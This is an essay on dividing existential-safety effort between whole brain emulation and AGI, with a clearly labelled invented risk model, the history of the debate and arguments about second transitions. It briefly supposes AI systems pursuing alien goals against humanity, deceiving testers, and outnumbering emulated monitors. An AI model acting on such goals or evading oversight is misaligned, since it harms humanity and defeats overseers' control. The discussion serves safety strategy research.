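# Dividing safety effort between whole brain emulation and AGI, and what information would improve the choice

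## Two routes to machine intelligence and the question of where effort should go

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan and run the model on a computer. If the copy were good enough, it would behave as the original brain would have. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. An emulation of a capable person could do that work too, so emulation and AI engineering are alternative routes to human-level machine intelligence.

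People who study the dangers of such machines have had to ask which route deserves their time and money. Their main concern is existential risk, meaning that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good future. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, described the basic worry about AGI, which is that a very capable system with its own goals would rearrange the world to suit them, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill us. An emulation seems less alien because it would start with the values of the person it copies. But according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene told a workshop, in rough terms, that emulation might let humanity keep pace with AI, or the work towards it might reveal the insights that make a dangerous superintelligent AI possible.

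### Copying a brain

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where a program can stand in for a machine by reproducing its low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches a system's outward results. An emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of detail.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a strict definition of the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose a system's state x(t) changes under inputs I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with state X(t), rule F and output function G simulates the system if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling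 of the states. Brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two histories diverge, so no model could pass the strict test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a softer test may be possible, which would require only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The model's behaviour would then be practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done.

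*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a language model trained on a person's diary from an emulation of that person's brain. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

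Emulations can also differ in what they preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual one, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills. A species generic emulation might be enough to do a job. The hope that emulations would be trustworthy depends on something closer to an individual emulation, because the known person's character is supposed to carry over.

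Whole brain emulation is attractive as engineering because nobody would need to understand how intelligence works. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that it requires only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. This assumes what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the fine workings stop mattering to higher-level behaviour. If no such level exists, they say, emulation is infeasible. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind their study, most experts put the required level between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the necessary level of biological detail as a central unresolved question.

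An emulation needs three inputs.

**Scanning.** Current methods work on dead tissue and destroy it. Technicians fix the brain chemically, then either slice it very thinly for an electron microscope or swell it with a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses, the junctions between neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (Binder, 2026) puts the resolution needed at roughly 15 nanometres. So far, researchers have completed wiring diagrams of whole adult fruit fly brains, but not of a whole mouse brain.

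Emulation needs a functional model as well as a wiring diagram, because the diagram doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs or how synapses change with experience. Binder thinks the responses, which take milliseconds to seconds, are probably tractable. The synaptic changes over hours and days, which learning and memory depend on, are much less well understood. Most demonstrations hold the synapses fixed. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory. Salamon guessed that computational neuroscience, the field that supplies these models, was the most likely bottleneck, and Binder likewise treats the rules for the slower synaptic changes as the critical uncertainty.

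An emulation's hardware must hold the state of every synapse and update it fast enough. Binder estimates that one emulation running at the speed of a biological brain would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class processors (the H100 is a standard data-centre chip for AI). The number depends more on memory than on processing speed.

Money from people who care about emulation would affect some of these inputs more than others. Mass markets drive computer hardware, as Sandberg and Bostrom observed, so it would improve even without interest in emulation. Scanning large volumes of tissue and automatically inferring function from the images are more specific to emulation and have little backing from elsewhere, so outside support for them could change the pace most.

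### Building intelligence without a copy

De novo AI is AI that engineers build without copying the brain. It includes the large models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Their developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the training produces the models' abilities.

Brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, lies between de novo AI and emulation. It borrows some of the brain's algorithms without reproducing any particular person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), treats the difference between emulation and brain-inspired AI as one of degree. A very close copy of a brain is an emulation, while a system that uses only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human. This is awkward for supporters of emulation, because brain-inspired AI could draw on the same neuroscience but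 lack the human values that made emulation appealing.

### Speeding and shaping

Effort can go into speeding a route, which makes the technology arrive earlier, or shaping it, which makes the technology safer if it arrives but does not change when it arrives.

A donor who funds more computational neuroscience speeds up emulation. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggested ways to shape it, such as using existing knowledge of human psychology to prepare for choosing whom to scan, and designing institutions in advance that would give emulations good reason to cooperate. A company speeds up AGI when it builds a bigger data centre to train its next model. A researcher shapes AGI by developing a test to catch deceptive behaviour in that model before release.

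Someone can consistently think emulation is the safer route, support work on its institutions, and still oppose funding faster brain scanners. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from assuming that a preference for one route settles whether to speed it up. Safety work and work that speeds up development do sometimes overlap. For example, better theory about how an ideal agent should make decisions once looked like groundwork for safe AGI, but it could also help someone build an unsafe AGI sooner.

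### Why the routes cannot be judged separately

A funder cannot choose between the two routes just by estimating how much risk a given sum removes on each, because the routes share inputs. Salamon noted that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would all speed brain-like AI as well as emulation, and she left open which they would speed more. Spillover is the advance in AI capabilities that emulation research causes. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom expected spillover before the research had produced even a crude and distorted copy of a human mind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes how this could happen: researchers will produce many partial emulations before a whole one, and AI developers would probably adopt any that proved powerful.

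AI also helps emulation research, so how soon emulation becomes possible depends partly on progress in AI. Tracing neurons through stacks of microscope images used to take enormous amounts of human labour, but AI software now does much of it. The software and faster microscopes have together cut the cost per reconstructed neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

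The order of arrival matters as well as speed. If emulations come first, their owners could copy them like any other software and, given enough hardware, run them faster than a biological brain. Some emulations would presumably be AI researchers. Salamon concluded that a world of emulations is not a stable end state, since if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. The arrival of more capable AI after emulations is called the second transition, and it brings its own risk. *Superintelligence 27*, which summarises a later chapter of Bostrom's book, reports his view that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

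If AGI comes first, it could do much of the remaining work on emulation, from tracing neurons to designing experiments, and the most dangerous step might already be over by the time emulations appeared. Salamon also mentioned a mixed sequence, in which a partly controlled AGI helps to produce emulations and the emulations then build a more sophisticated AGI. Spending on either route can change the odds of all these sequences.

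### Where the question came from

The technical groundwork for emulation came from a workshop held on 26 and 27 May 2007 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. Experts on brain scanning, computing and neurobiology discussed whether emulation was feasible. They deliberately set aside its social and ethical consequences, including safety, because they thought a better understanding of the brain should come first. Sandberg and Bostrom published the resulting Roadmap the next year and listed AI among the useful applications of partial results from emulation research. Within a few years, people in the same small circle saw that application as the main drawback of the research.

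The strategic question took shape around the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence. Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* describes synthetic AI and brain emulation as the two main pathways that speakers discussed there. At the 2009 Summit, Salamon spoke on shaping an "intelligence explosion", a rapid runaway growth in machine intelligence, and Sandberg presented the Roadmap. Salamon later reported that the vast majority of participants informally polled at a workshop there believed emulation would allow a safer entrance to AGI.

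The poll is weak evidence because Salamon gave neither the number of people nor the wording of the question, and those present had come to an event where emulation was a leading topic. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that suggests how much the audience could matter. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% included whole brain emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI did. The question concerned feasibility, not safety, but the answers show that enthusiasm for emulation was limited to certain groups.

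The Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to study the question more rigorously. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, Shulman (2010) examined groups of copied emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He argued that such groups could increase the risk of human values being overridden, but could also help solve global coordination problems. The Institute's plans for 2010 included a separate paper comparing emulation and AGI as sources of existential risk. That paper fell behind schedule, and Shulman and Sandberg later reworked it as a journal submission. Shulman was already warning that the route most likely to end well is not necessarily where additional effort would do the most good.

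In 2011, Salamon gave a talk on her joint work with Shulman. She thought emulation probably improved humanity's chances. She was least sure whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI, and she concluded that accelerating the research was at least worth investigating.

A two-day workshop after that year's Singularity Summit reached the opposite view. The group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation. The tiebreaker was that doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which the participants thought probably made a good outcome less likely. The workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how these opinions were gathered. Its conclusion does not reverse the 2009 poll's result, because the poll asked which order of arrival would be safer, not whether to accelerate emulation technology.

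In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom could contrast emulation, which had a well-defined goal, with AI, where nobody could clearly measure the distance to success. Large AI models have since changed the situation. AI now attracts spending on the order of hundreds of billions of dollars, while Binder puts funding specific to emulation in the low tens of millions a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Emulation research has continued. In May 2023 Sandberg and Allison Duettmann chaired a new meeting in Oxford, the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), and the 2025 report documents large gains in recording, mapping and modelling small brains. Still, Binder expects AGI well before any human emulation, and thinks that even with AGI's help an emulation would probably take about a year or more. A funder today therefore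 has to consider both Salamon's question of whether emulation could be made to come first and what emulation could contribute if it comes second.

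## The allocation written as a decision problem

Asking which route would leave humanity safer if it came first is different from asking where an extra year of research or an extra million dollars would remove the most risk. Shulman relied on this distinction in 2010 when he warned against an argument that we should pursue emulation because it is safer. He agreed that it would probably be better for emulation to come first, but thought it much less clear that accelerating emulation was the best use of the next dollar.

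A route's conditional risk is the chance of catastrophe if that route comes first. The marginal effect of effort is the change in total risk from one more unit of it. Shulman traced some of the uncertainty to facts nobody can change, such as which algorithms for intelligence exist and how one technology leads to another. The rest came from how much people would do about the problem and how well their efforts would work. Conditional risk depends mostly on the facts nobody can change, but marginal effects depend heavily on what people can achieve.

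A small model makes the difference easier to see. All of its numbers are invented, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

### Three possible first arrivals

Suppose that exactly one of emulation, brain-inspired AI and de novo AI comes first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares the same three routes. Each route has a probability of coming first and a risk if it does, and the product of the two is its contribution to total risk.

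| What comes first | Probability | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | 0.02 | 0.1925 | 0.00385 |
| Brain-inspired AI | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.03200 |
| De novo AI | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27000 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.30585 |

Total risk is about 30.6%. In symbols, with p for a probability, r for a conditional risk and the subscripts E, B and D for the three routes:

R = p_E r_E + p_B r_B + p_D r_D

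The ranking of the risks follows Eth, who drew expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. Safety falls at first as a system becomes more brain-like, because brains are messy and messy systems are harder to align with any chosen values. It rises again close to a full copy, because the copy has human values. Brain-inspired AI is at the bottom of the curve. Eth based the curve on an argument rather than data, so it supports the order of the three numbers but not their size.

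Emulation needs a longer calculation because of the second transition. Let a be the risk while emulations are arriving and settling in, and let b be the risk of the second transition if humanity gets that far. Humanity has to survive both stages, so:

r_E = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.1925

We set a to 0.05 and b to 0.15. The value of a covers dangers such as the self-sacrificing groups of copies that Shulman described. Setting b higher than a follows Eth's view that the later shift to de novo AI would probably be much more dangerous than the arrival of emulations. Setting b below 0.30, the risk when biological humans build de novo AI themselves, assumes that emulations would handle the job better. *Superintelligence 27* gives some reasons to expect this. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so new AI would have less of an advantage over them, and the group leading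 in emulation might be able to develop AI with little interference from rivals.

Emulation's advantage depends heavily on b. If emulations were no better than we are at building safe AI, b would be 0.30 and r_E would be 0.335, which is worse than going straight to de novo AI. This is the argument Eth attributed to Bostrom, that humanity has to face de novo AI eventually and might as well face only one transition. With a at 0.05, emulation is the safer first arrival only if b is below about 0.263. The value assumed for b is below that threshold, so the model builds in the main premise of emulation's supporters.

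### Three uses of one unit of effort

Effort can lower total risk by making a route safer or by changing which route comes first. For a small change, written with Δ:

ΔR ≈ (p_E Δr_E + p_B Δr_B + p_D Δr_D) + (r_E Δp_E + r_B Δp_B + r_D Δp_D)

The terms in the first bracket describe shaping, where a cut in a route's risk counts only in proportion to the chance that the route comes first. The terms in the second bracket describe speeding, where only the differences between conditional risks matter, because the probabilities must add up to one and raising one route's chance of coming first lowers the combined chance of the others by the same amount.

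A unit of effort here is the same fixed sum of money for every use. The gains are small enough to state in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk.

**Shaping AGI.** Suppose a unit of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend, lowers the risk from de novo AI by 0.0005, from 0.3000 to 0.2995. De novo AI comes first with probability 0.90, so:

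gain = p_D × 0.0005 = 0.90 × 0.0005 = 0.00045, or 4.5 basis points

**Speeding emulation.** Suppose a unit spent on scanning and neuroscience moves 0.002 of probability from de novo AI to emulation and, through spillover, another 0.001 to brain-inspired AI. The shift to emulation helps because its figure of 0.1925 is lower than de novo AI's 0.30, but the shift to brain-inspired AI hurts because its figure is higher, at 0.40.

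gain = 0.002 × (r_D − r_E) − 0.001 × (r_B − r_D)

gain = 0.002 × 0.1075 − 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.000215 − 0.000100 = 0.000115, or 1.15 basis points

**Shaping emulation.** Suppose a unit spent on rules and institutions for emulations lowers a by 0.01, from 0.05 to 0.04. This lowers r_E by only 0.01(1 − b), because a fraction b of the futures saved at this stage still end in catastrophe at the second transition.

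gain = p_E × (1 − b) × 0.01 = 0.02 × 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.00017, or 1.7 basis points

On these numbers the unit should go to shaping AGI. Work on emulation's safety comes next, ahead of work to make emulation arrive sooner.

### How much spillover cancels the benefit

Spillover reduced the gain from speeding emulation from 2.15 basis points to 1.15. More spillover would have turned it into a loss. Let s be the probability that moves to brain-inspired AI for each unit of probability that moves to emulation. In the example s is 0.001/0.002, or 0.5. The gain is then:

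gain = Δp_E × [(r_D − r_E) − s (r_B − r_D)]

Setting the bracket to zero gives the break-even spillover ratio:

s* = (r_D − r_E) / (r_B − r_D) = 0.1075 / 0.10 = 1.075

Research on emulation increases total risk if it raises the chance of brain-inspired AI more than 1.075 times as much as it raises the chance of emulation. This threshold is the same however effective the research is, so above it, a larger grant increases total risk further.

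Salamon left the size of this ratio as an open question, and the formula adds a threshold to compare it with. Eth supported accelerating emulation on a stricter condition, that the chance of brain-inspired AI coming first falls or stays the same, so that s is zero or negative. That condition is safe whenever emulation is the safer route, but it is stricter than the model requires, because some spillover is worth accepting if emulation gains enough.

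The break-even ratio depends heavily on the risks assigned to the routes. It would double to 2.15 if brain-inspired AI had a risk of 0.35 instead of 0.40. If brain-inspired AI were no more dangerous than de novo AI, no amount of this kind of spillover would cancel the benefit of speeding emulation. If b were above 0.263, the ratio would be negative, and speeding emulation would be harmful even without spillover.

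No one has measured s, and it probably varies across emulation research, because a better microscope and a better theory of learning in the cortex would help AI developers to different degrees. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* implies that s is high for the research as a whole. A later section assesses the evidence for this.

### Why the safer route may not deserve the effort

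Emulation has the lowest conditional risk in the table, but both ways of working on it yield less than alignment research. Shaping emulation yields less than shaping de novo AI mostly because the work is less likely to be used. The model assumes that emulation's first stage is far easier to improve, since a unit of effort removes 0.01 of risk there and only 0.0005 from de novo AI, a ratio of 20 to 1. But de novo AI is 45 times as likely to come first, and some of the benefit of shaping emulation is lost in the second transition, so shaping emulation yields less than half as much.

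Even if emulations themselves carried no risk (a = 0), speeding emulation would gain less than half as much as shaping AGI. The second transition would leave r_E at 0.15, so the gain from speeding would be only 2.0 basis points. Speeding would come out ahead, with a gain of 5.0 basis points against 4.5, only if the second transition were also harmless.

Speeding emulation also faces a difficulty that the assumed 0.002 hides. Bringing a technology forward changes what comes first only if the race was close. Suppose a grant brings emulation forward by a year and leaves AI's date alone. The grant changes the winner only in futures where emulation would otherwise have lost by less than a year. If those futures have a total probability of one in 500, the grant moves 0.002. If emulation would nearly always have lost by decades, the grant moves almost nothing, even though it achieved exactly what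 the donor paid for. For a small acceleration of Δt years:

Δp_E ≈ f(0) × Δt

where f(0) is the probability, per year of lag, that emulation and its nearest rival arrive at about the same time. A donor therefore needs an estimate of how likely a close finish is as well as an estimate of when emulation will arrive.

*Superintelligence 27* lists beliefs that should make someone more inclined to promote emulation, and most of them change a term in these formulas. People who doubt that humans can solve the control problem (keeping a far more capable AI from acting against us) will set r_D higher, and may also expect less from each unit of alignment research. People who worry less about brain-inspired AI will set r_B lower, and people who worry less about the second transition will set b lower. People who expect emulation and AI to arrive close together will set f(0) higher. Someone who holds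 all these beliefs could correctly calculate the opposite ranking from the one above.

### Alignment work on the other branches

The figure of 4.5 basis points includes the benefit of alignment research only in futures where de novo AI comes first. Some of that research should also help in the other futures, because emulated researchers facing the second transition would need a way to make AGI safe and could start from whatever biological researchers had already worked out.

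Suppose the same unit of research also cuts the risk from brain-inspired AI by 0.0005 and the risk of the second transition by 0.0005. The total gain becomes:

0.90 × 0.0005 + 0.08 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.00050, or 5.0 basis points

The factor of 0.95 is included because the second transition matters only if humanity survives the arrival of emulations. The extra half a basis point is modest and comes almost entirely from brain-inspired AI. Full transfer is also least plausible for brain-inspired AI, because methods developed for engineered systems may fit brain-like ones badly if those are messier. With no transfer to brain-inspired AI, the gain would be about 4.6 basis points.

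The extra half point matters less than how much the gain depends on the odds. Institutions for emulations are useful only if emulations appear, whereas alignment research keeps much of its value whichever route comes first. A funder who has badly misjudged the odds therefore loses less by choosing alignment research. If emulation were certain to come first, shaping it would clearly be better, at 85 basis points a unit, but a unit of alignment research would still remove 4.75 through the second transition.

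### Dividing a larger budget

One unit should go wherever it does the most good. With a larger budget, returns diminish because the best projects and the most suitable people get funded early, and later money achieves less. Each further unit should therefore go to the use with the highest marginal gain at that point. Once the whole budget is allocated this way, every funded use has the same marginal gain, and every unfunded use has a lower one. If two funded uses differed, moving a unit from the one with the lower marginal gain to the one with the higher would reduce risk further.

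Suppose the marginal gain from each use halves with every 10 units spent on it. Shaping AGI starts at 4.5 basis points a unit, and it takes about 14 units to bring that down to 1.7, the starting gain for shaping emulation. A funder with 10 units should therefore spend them all on shaping AGI. One with 20 should spend about 17 on shaping AGI and 3 on shaping emulation, which leaves both at about 1.4 basis points a unit. Speeding emulation gets nothing until the budget passes about 25 units, because its first unit would gain only 1.15 basis points.

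Someone can thus believe that AGI safety deserves most of the effort and emulation deserves some, because the first few units of effort in a neglected area can reduce risk more than the hundredth in a crowded one. The split has no value as insurance in this model, since the aim is to minimise expected risk and every basis point of risk counts the same.

The ideal division applies to everyone's combined spending, including money others have already given. A donor whose gift is too small to change either field's marginal returns much should normally give all of it to the field with the higher marginal gain at the time, even if the ideal division for the whole community is 17 to 3. If the community has already overfunded AGI safety relative to that division, the whole gift should go to emulation.

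The halving rule also treats the three uses as independent, which is not quite true. Making emulation safer raises the benefit of speeding it up, and speeding it up makes the safety work more valuable because that work is more likely to be needed. Making de novo AI safer weakens the case for speeding up emulation, since it narrows the gap between the two routes. These interactions are tiny for one unit, but a funder planning to change a whole field would have to include them.

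### People are harder to move than money

The comparison so far assumes that a unit of effort is equally productive wherever it goes. This is roughly true of uncommitted money, but much less true of specialists, such as a neuroscientist who has spent fifteen years studying synapses.

In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that scientists' work has less impact the further it lies from their previous research. They found this penalty across fields, career stages and funding contexts, and also in the research that scientists turned to during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the need to adapt was obvious.

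Recruiting people early in their careers may not avoid the penalty for changing fields, even though they have less expertise, fewer contacts and less of a reputation to give up than established scientists. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty at admission to doctoral programmes. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although the paper calls that evidence only suggestive.

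Periods of upheaval may be different. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning researchers during the shift to deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). It found that the link between adapting and later impact depended more on circumstances. The standards for judging research were changing along with the field. But the people who moved furthest may have been those whose skills transferred well, so we can't infer from their success how everyone else would have done.

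Let t be the fraction of productivity that a researcher keeps when moving from emulation to AGI safety. In the model, someone who shapes emulation gains 1.7 basis points per unit by staying and 4.5t by moving, so moving is better if t is above about 0.38. For someone who speeds emulation, the threshold is about 0.26. Both thresholds are fairly low, and many people might meet them after some retraining. An AGI safety researcher would have to become more than two and a half times as productive to justify moving into emulation safety.

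The studies of career changes cannot be used to estimate t, because they measured admissions, degrees and scholarly impact, and research can attract many citations without making anything safer. They do support the idea that the best division of new money may differ from the best division of people already at work. If a researcher's current project has a spillover ratio above 1.075, then on these numbers stopping it would reduce risk even without retraining.

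### What the model leaves out

The model includes how speeding up emulation changes the odds of what comes first, but it leaves out the harm from machine intelligence arriving sooner, which was the tiebreaker for the 2011 workshop. The whole gain of 1.15 basis points would disappear if a unit of emulation research sped up AI, left less time to prepare, and so raised the risk from de novo AI by just 0.00013. Some people would count an earlier arrival as a benefit. *Superintelligence 27* notes that speed looks attractive on a person-affecting view, which gives weight to people who already exist and not to those who might, because advanced technology could save people who would otherwise die this century.

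The timing of the effort also matters, which a model misses if it gives a unit of effort the same effect whenever it is spent. Shulman wondered whether the theory behind safe AI takes longer to develop than institutions for emulations, in which case the theory should be funded first. He noted that the reverse might be true if those institutions needed decades to build political influence. He also suggested that a transition people can see coming will attract help from those who don't usually plan far ahead. A far-sighted donor might then do more good on whichever route would give less warning.

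The probabilities add up to one, which assumes that one of the technologies always arrives and that no other catastrophe happens first. They also stay fixed unless the donor changes them. A long international halt to AI development would make emulation more likely to arrive first, which would raise the return on both kinds of emulation work. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder roughly estimates a return of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars for a $100 million programme, with most of the value coming from a scenario like this. That estimate cannot be used to check the invented figures, because a unit of effort here has no dollar price.

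The model assigns no value to emulations that arrive after AGI. This is a serious omission if emulations arrive a few years after AGI and could still help people supervise it or decide what to do with it. Their value would then depend on what was still undecided when they arrived.

Finally, the model classifies every future only as a catastrophe or not, and leaves out the emulations' own welfare. Bradley and Saad, in a 2025 paper on AI systems that merit moral consideration, argued that humanity has to avoid both losing control of such systems and mistreating them, and that doing both would be extremely hard. The same conflict could arise with emulations. Salamon suggested that operators could test an emulated person, reboot the copy from the beginning and test it again until its behaviour in a carefully defined role was predictable, though she added that moral objections might prevent this.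 In the model, such a programme would lower a and count as pure gain, even if the emulation were conscious and the process mistreated it.

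## The case for getting emulation first

In the invented model, getting emulation first was safer because of the assumption that emulated people would handle the later step to de novo AI better than biological people would, with a 15% risk of catastrophe instead of 30%. Salamon's 2011 talk on her joint work with Shulman gives reasons for this kind of assumption.

Salamon claimed that the present situation cannot last. She named four outcomes that would persist once reached: extinction, totalitarianism, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion and a controlled one. Business as usual and a world of emulations both eventually lead to one of these, but she argued that getting emulation first makes a good outcome more likely. Showing that emulations would be dangerous does not refute this argument, because the alternative, biological humans building AGI directly, would be dangerous too.

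### Human values and known psychology

Emulations of most people would inherit human values, such as wanting other people to stay alive. Salamon thought it would be very hard to give a powerful engineered AI values like these. Values differ starkly between animal species, and the range of values a machine could have seems much wider.

Human values offer only limited protection, though, as Salamon acknowledged by showing a picture of marching soldiers when she made this point. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, warns in its profile *Whole brain emulation* that digital people would not age or die, so they could lock in their values for a very long time. In the worst cases, this could produce a stable totalitarian regime. An emulated tyrant would probably still want some people around, whereas an AI with alien goals might have no use for any. So the premise supports the modest claim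 that disasters caused by emulations are more likely to resemble those caused by humans.

Even this claim depends on the emulation being a good copy. *Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's concern that an emulation might need higher fidelity to preserve someone's values than to do profitable work. A company selling emulated labour could stop improving its copies once customers were satisfied, and customers might not notice that a competent emulated accountant had lost some of the original person's conscience.

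Salamon's next premise was that people can design institutions for emulations in advance. The economist Robin Hanson has tried to predict the world those institutions would govern. According to the Foresight Institute's report on its 2023 workshop, he applied standard supply and demand to a world of cheap emulations and predicted that most would be copies of the most productive humans, working long hours for subsistence wages. A legislature could use that forecast today to debate a minimum standard of living for emulations.

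80,000 Hours adds that emulation should give more warning than other forms of AI, because researchers will very likely emulate simple animals such as roundworms before they emulate people. This seems right, but the contrast with AGI was sharper in 2011, when nobody knew what kind of system AGI would be. Developers can now study large AI models that may be its predecessors, so some of the preparation Salamon thought possible only for emulation is possible for AI too.

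### Turning a lead into time for safety work

Salamon's most distinctive argument is that emulation could give the leader in an arms race far more time for safety work. Rivals who fear losing a race to AGI have a reason to skip that work, while a project with a secure lead has less reason to. Her example of a lead was the atomic bomb, where the United States was four years ahead of the next country. If a project with the same lead could run emulated researchers 1,000 times faster than biological people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work before a rival caught up.

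The speed-up may be much smaller. Binder estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, which would give them twenty subjective years in four calendar years. A later section examines the hardware behind that estimate.

The project also has to keep its lead. An emulation is a file, so a rival who steals it gets the same fast researchers. The project also has to spend the extra time on safety, even though it could use that time to extend its lead.

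A long lead is also worth less if alignment research depends on experiments. Faster thinkers finish theoretical work sooner because it is mostly thinking, but an experiment on a large AI model takes as long as the computers take to run it. To a researcher running 1,000 times faster than a biological human, a one-week training run would feel like 19 years. The argument is strongest if safe AI comes out of mathematics and decision theory, as many people in Salamon's circle expected in 2011.

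Salamon also argued that emulations would speed up as computers did. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI risk researcher, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Faster computers let less capable people build dangerous AI without improving their ability to understand what they are building. If C is the amount of computing available for AI experiments per calendar year, emulations running at k times human speed have C/k per subjective year. Chips that are twice as fast double both C and k, so the emulations still have the same amount of computing per subjective year.

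This works only for improvements that make each emulation faster. A company that buys twice as many chips doubles C without changing k, and a more efficient training method has a similar effect. So emulations would gain some protection from progress in computing, but less than the joke implies.

Salamon added in the abstract of her 2011 talk that fast emulations, run in many copies, could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AGI. But AI can be copied too. By Binder's figures, the chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier AI model, so the monitors could be heavily outnumbered.

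### One transition or two

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulation in the first transition, and had doubts about each of them.

Emulations' performance might be easier to understand than AI's. However, nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and engineers can design an AI to be understandable. Emulations might also inherit human values, though there are worries about fidelity and human nature. Finally, they might produce a slower take-off (a more gradual rise to superhuman capability), since they would be faster and more numerous than biological people but not much cleverer. The summary questions this last point. For example, an emulation missing one essential ingredient may be useless until researchers supply it, and then become useful very quickly.

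A slower take-off would give society longer to respond, but it would also give rival groups longer to catch up. That makes it more likely that several powers will compete and none will have overall control, a multipolar outcome that Bostrom counted as a disadvantage. This outcome also conflicts with Salamon's argument about leads, which works best when one project pulls far ahead. An advocate of emulation can expect either a gradual transition shared by many groups or a long period in which the leader works undisturbed, but should not count the full benefit of both.

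Bostrom thought AI would probably be easier to control at the second transition if the gap in ability between it and its overseers was smaller. Emulations smarter than biological humans would narrow that gap further. These are also reasons to expect less risk at the second transition than from going directly to de novo AI.

The model can also show how much risk the first transition could carry before it outweighed this benefit. With a, b and r_D as before (the risks from emulation's arrival, from the second transition and from going straight to de novo AI), emulation is the safer first arrival if:

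a < 1 − (1 − r_D) / (1 − b)

If r_D is 0.30 and b is 0.15, both invented figures, emulation could carry a risk of up to 17.6% and still be worth getting first. If b were 0.25, the limit would be 6.7%, so the case depends on emulation making the second transition substantially safer.

One obvious reason to doubt that improvement is that an exact copy of an AI researcher has the same judgement and blind spots as the original, and would presumably make the same mistakes sooner. Any improvement has to come from the emulations' circumstances. Salamon suggested that potentially immortal people might take a longer view and fewer risks, and that having lived through one radical change might lead them to take the next one seriously. But people who owed their existence to a risky technology might equally conclude that risky technologies tend to turn out well, and there is no evidence either way.

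Later supporters have instead argued on economic grounds that companies would have less reason to build AI if emulated workers could do most of what AI does. They add that emulated people would fear being copied and enslaved on private servers, so their society might police large computers, which would make unauthorised AI projects harder to hide. Critics reply that an economy full of emulations would grow so fast that even a small share of it could pay for more AI research than is done today.

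The economic argument also holds only if emulated labour is cheap. Binder estimates that it would cost $8,000 to $40,000 per person-hour, or 40 to 200 times the price of hiring a biological professional. At that price, emulations would do little to reduce the demand for AI. Better policing is more plausible, since it depends on people's fears and could begin while emulations were still rare.

Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation depended on several conditions, most of which already appear in the model. He also thought promoting it made more sense for someone who worries less about multipolar outcomes and wants superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late. The timing preference presumably matters because emulation could not arrive very soon however much anyone spent on it, but promoting it could shorten a very long wait.

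### Copying, editing and competition

Even a perfect copy has the original person's values only at the moment of the scan. After that, it may live for many subjective years in an environment unlike any humans have known.

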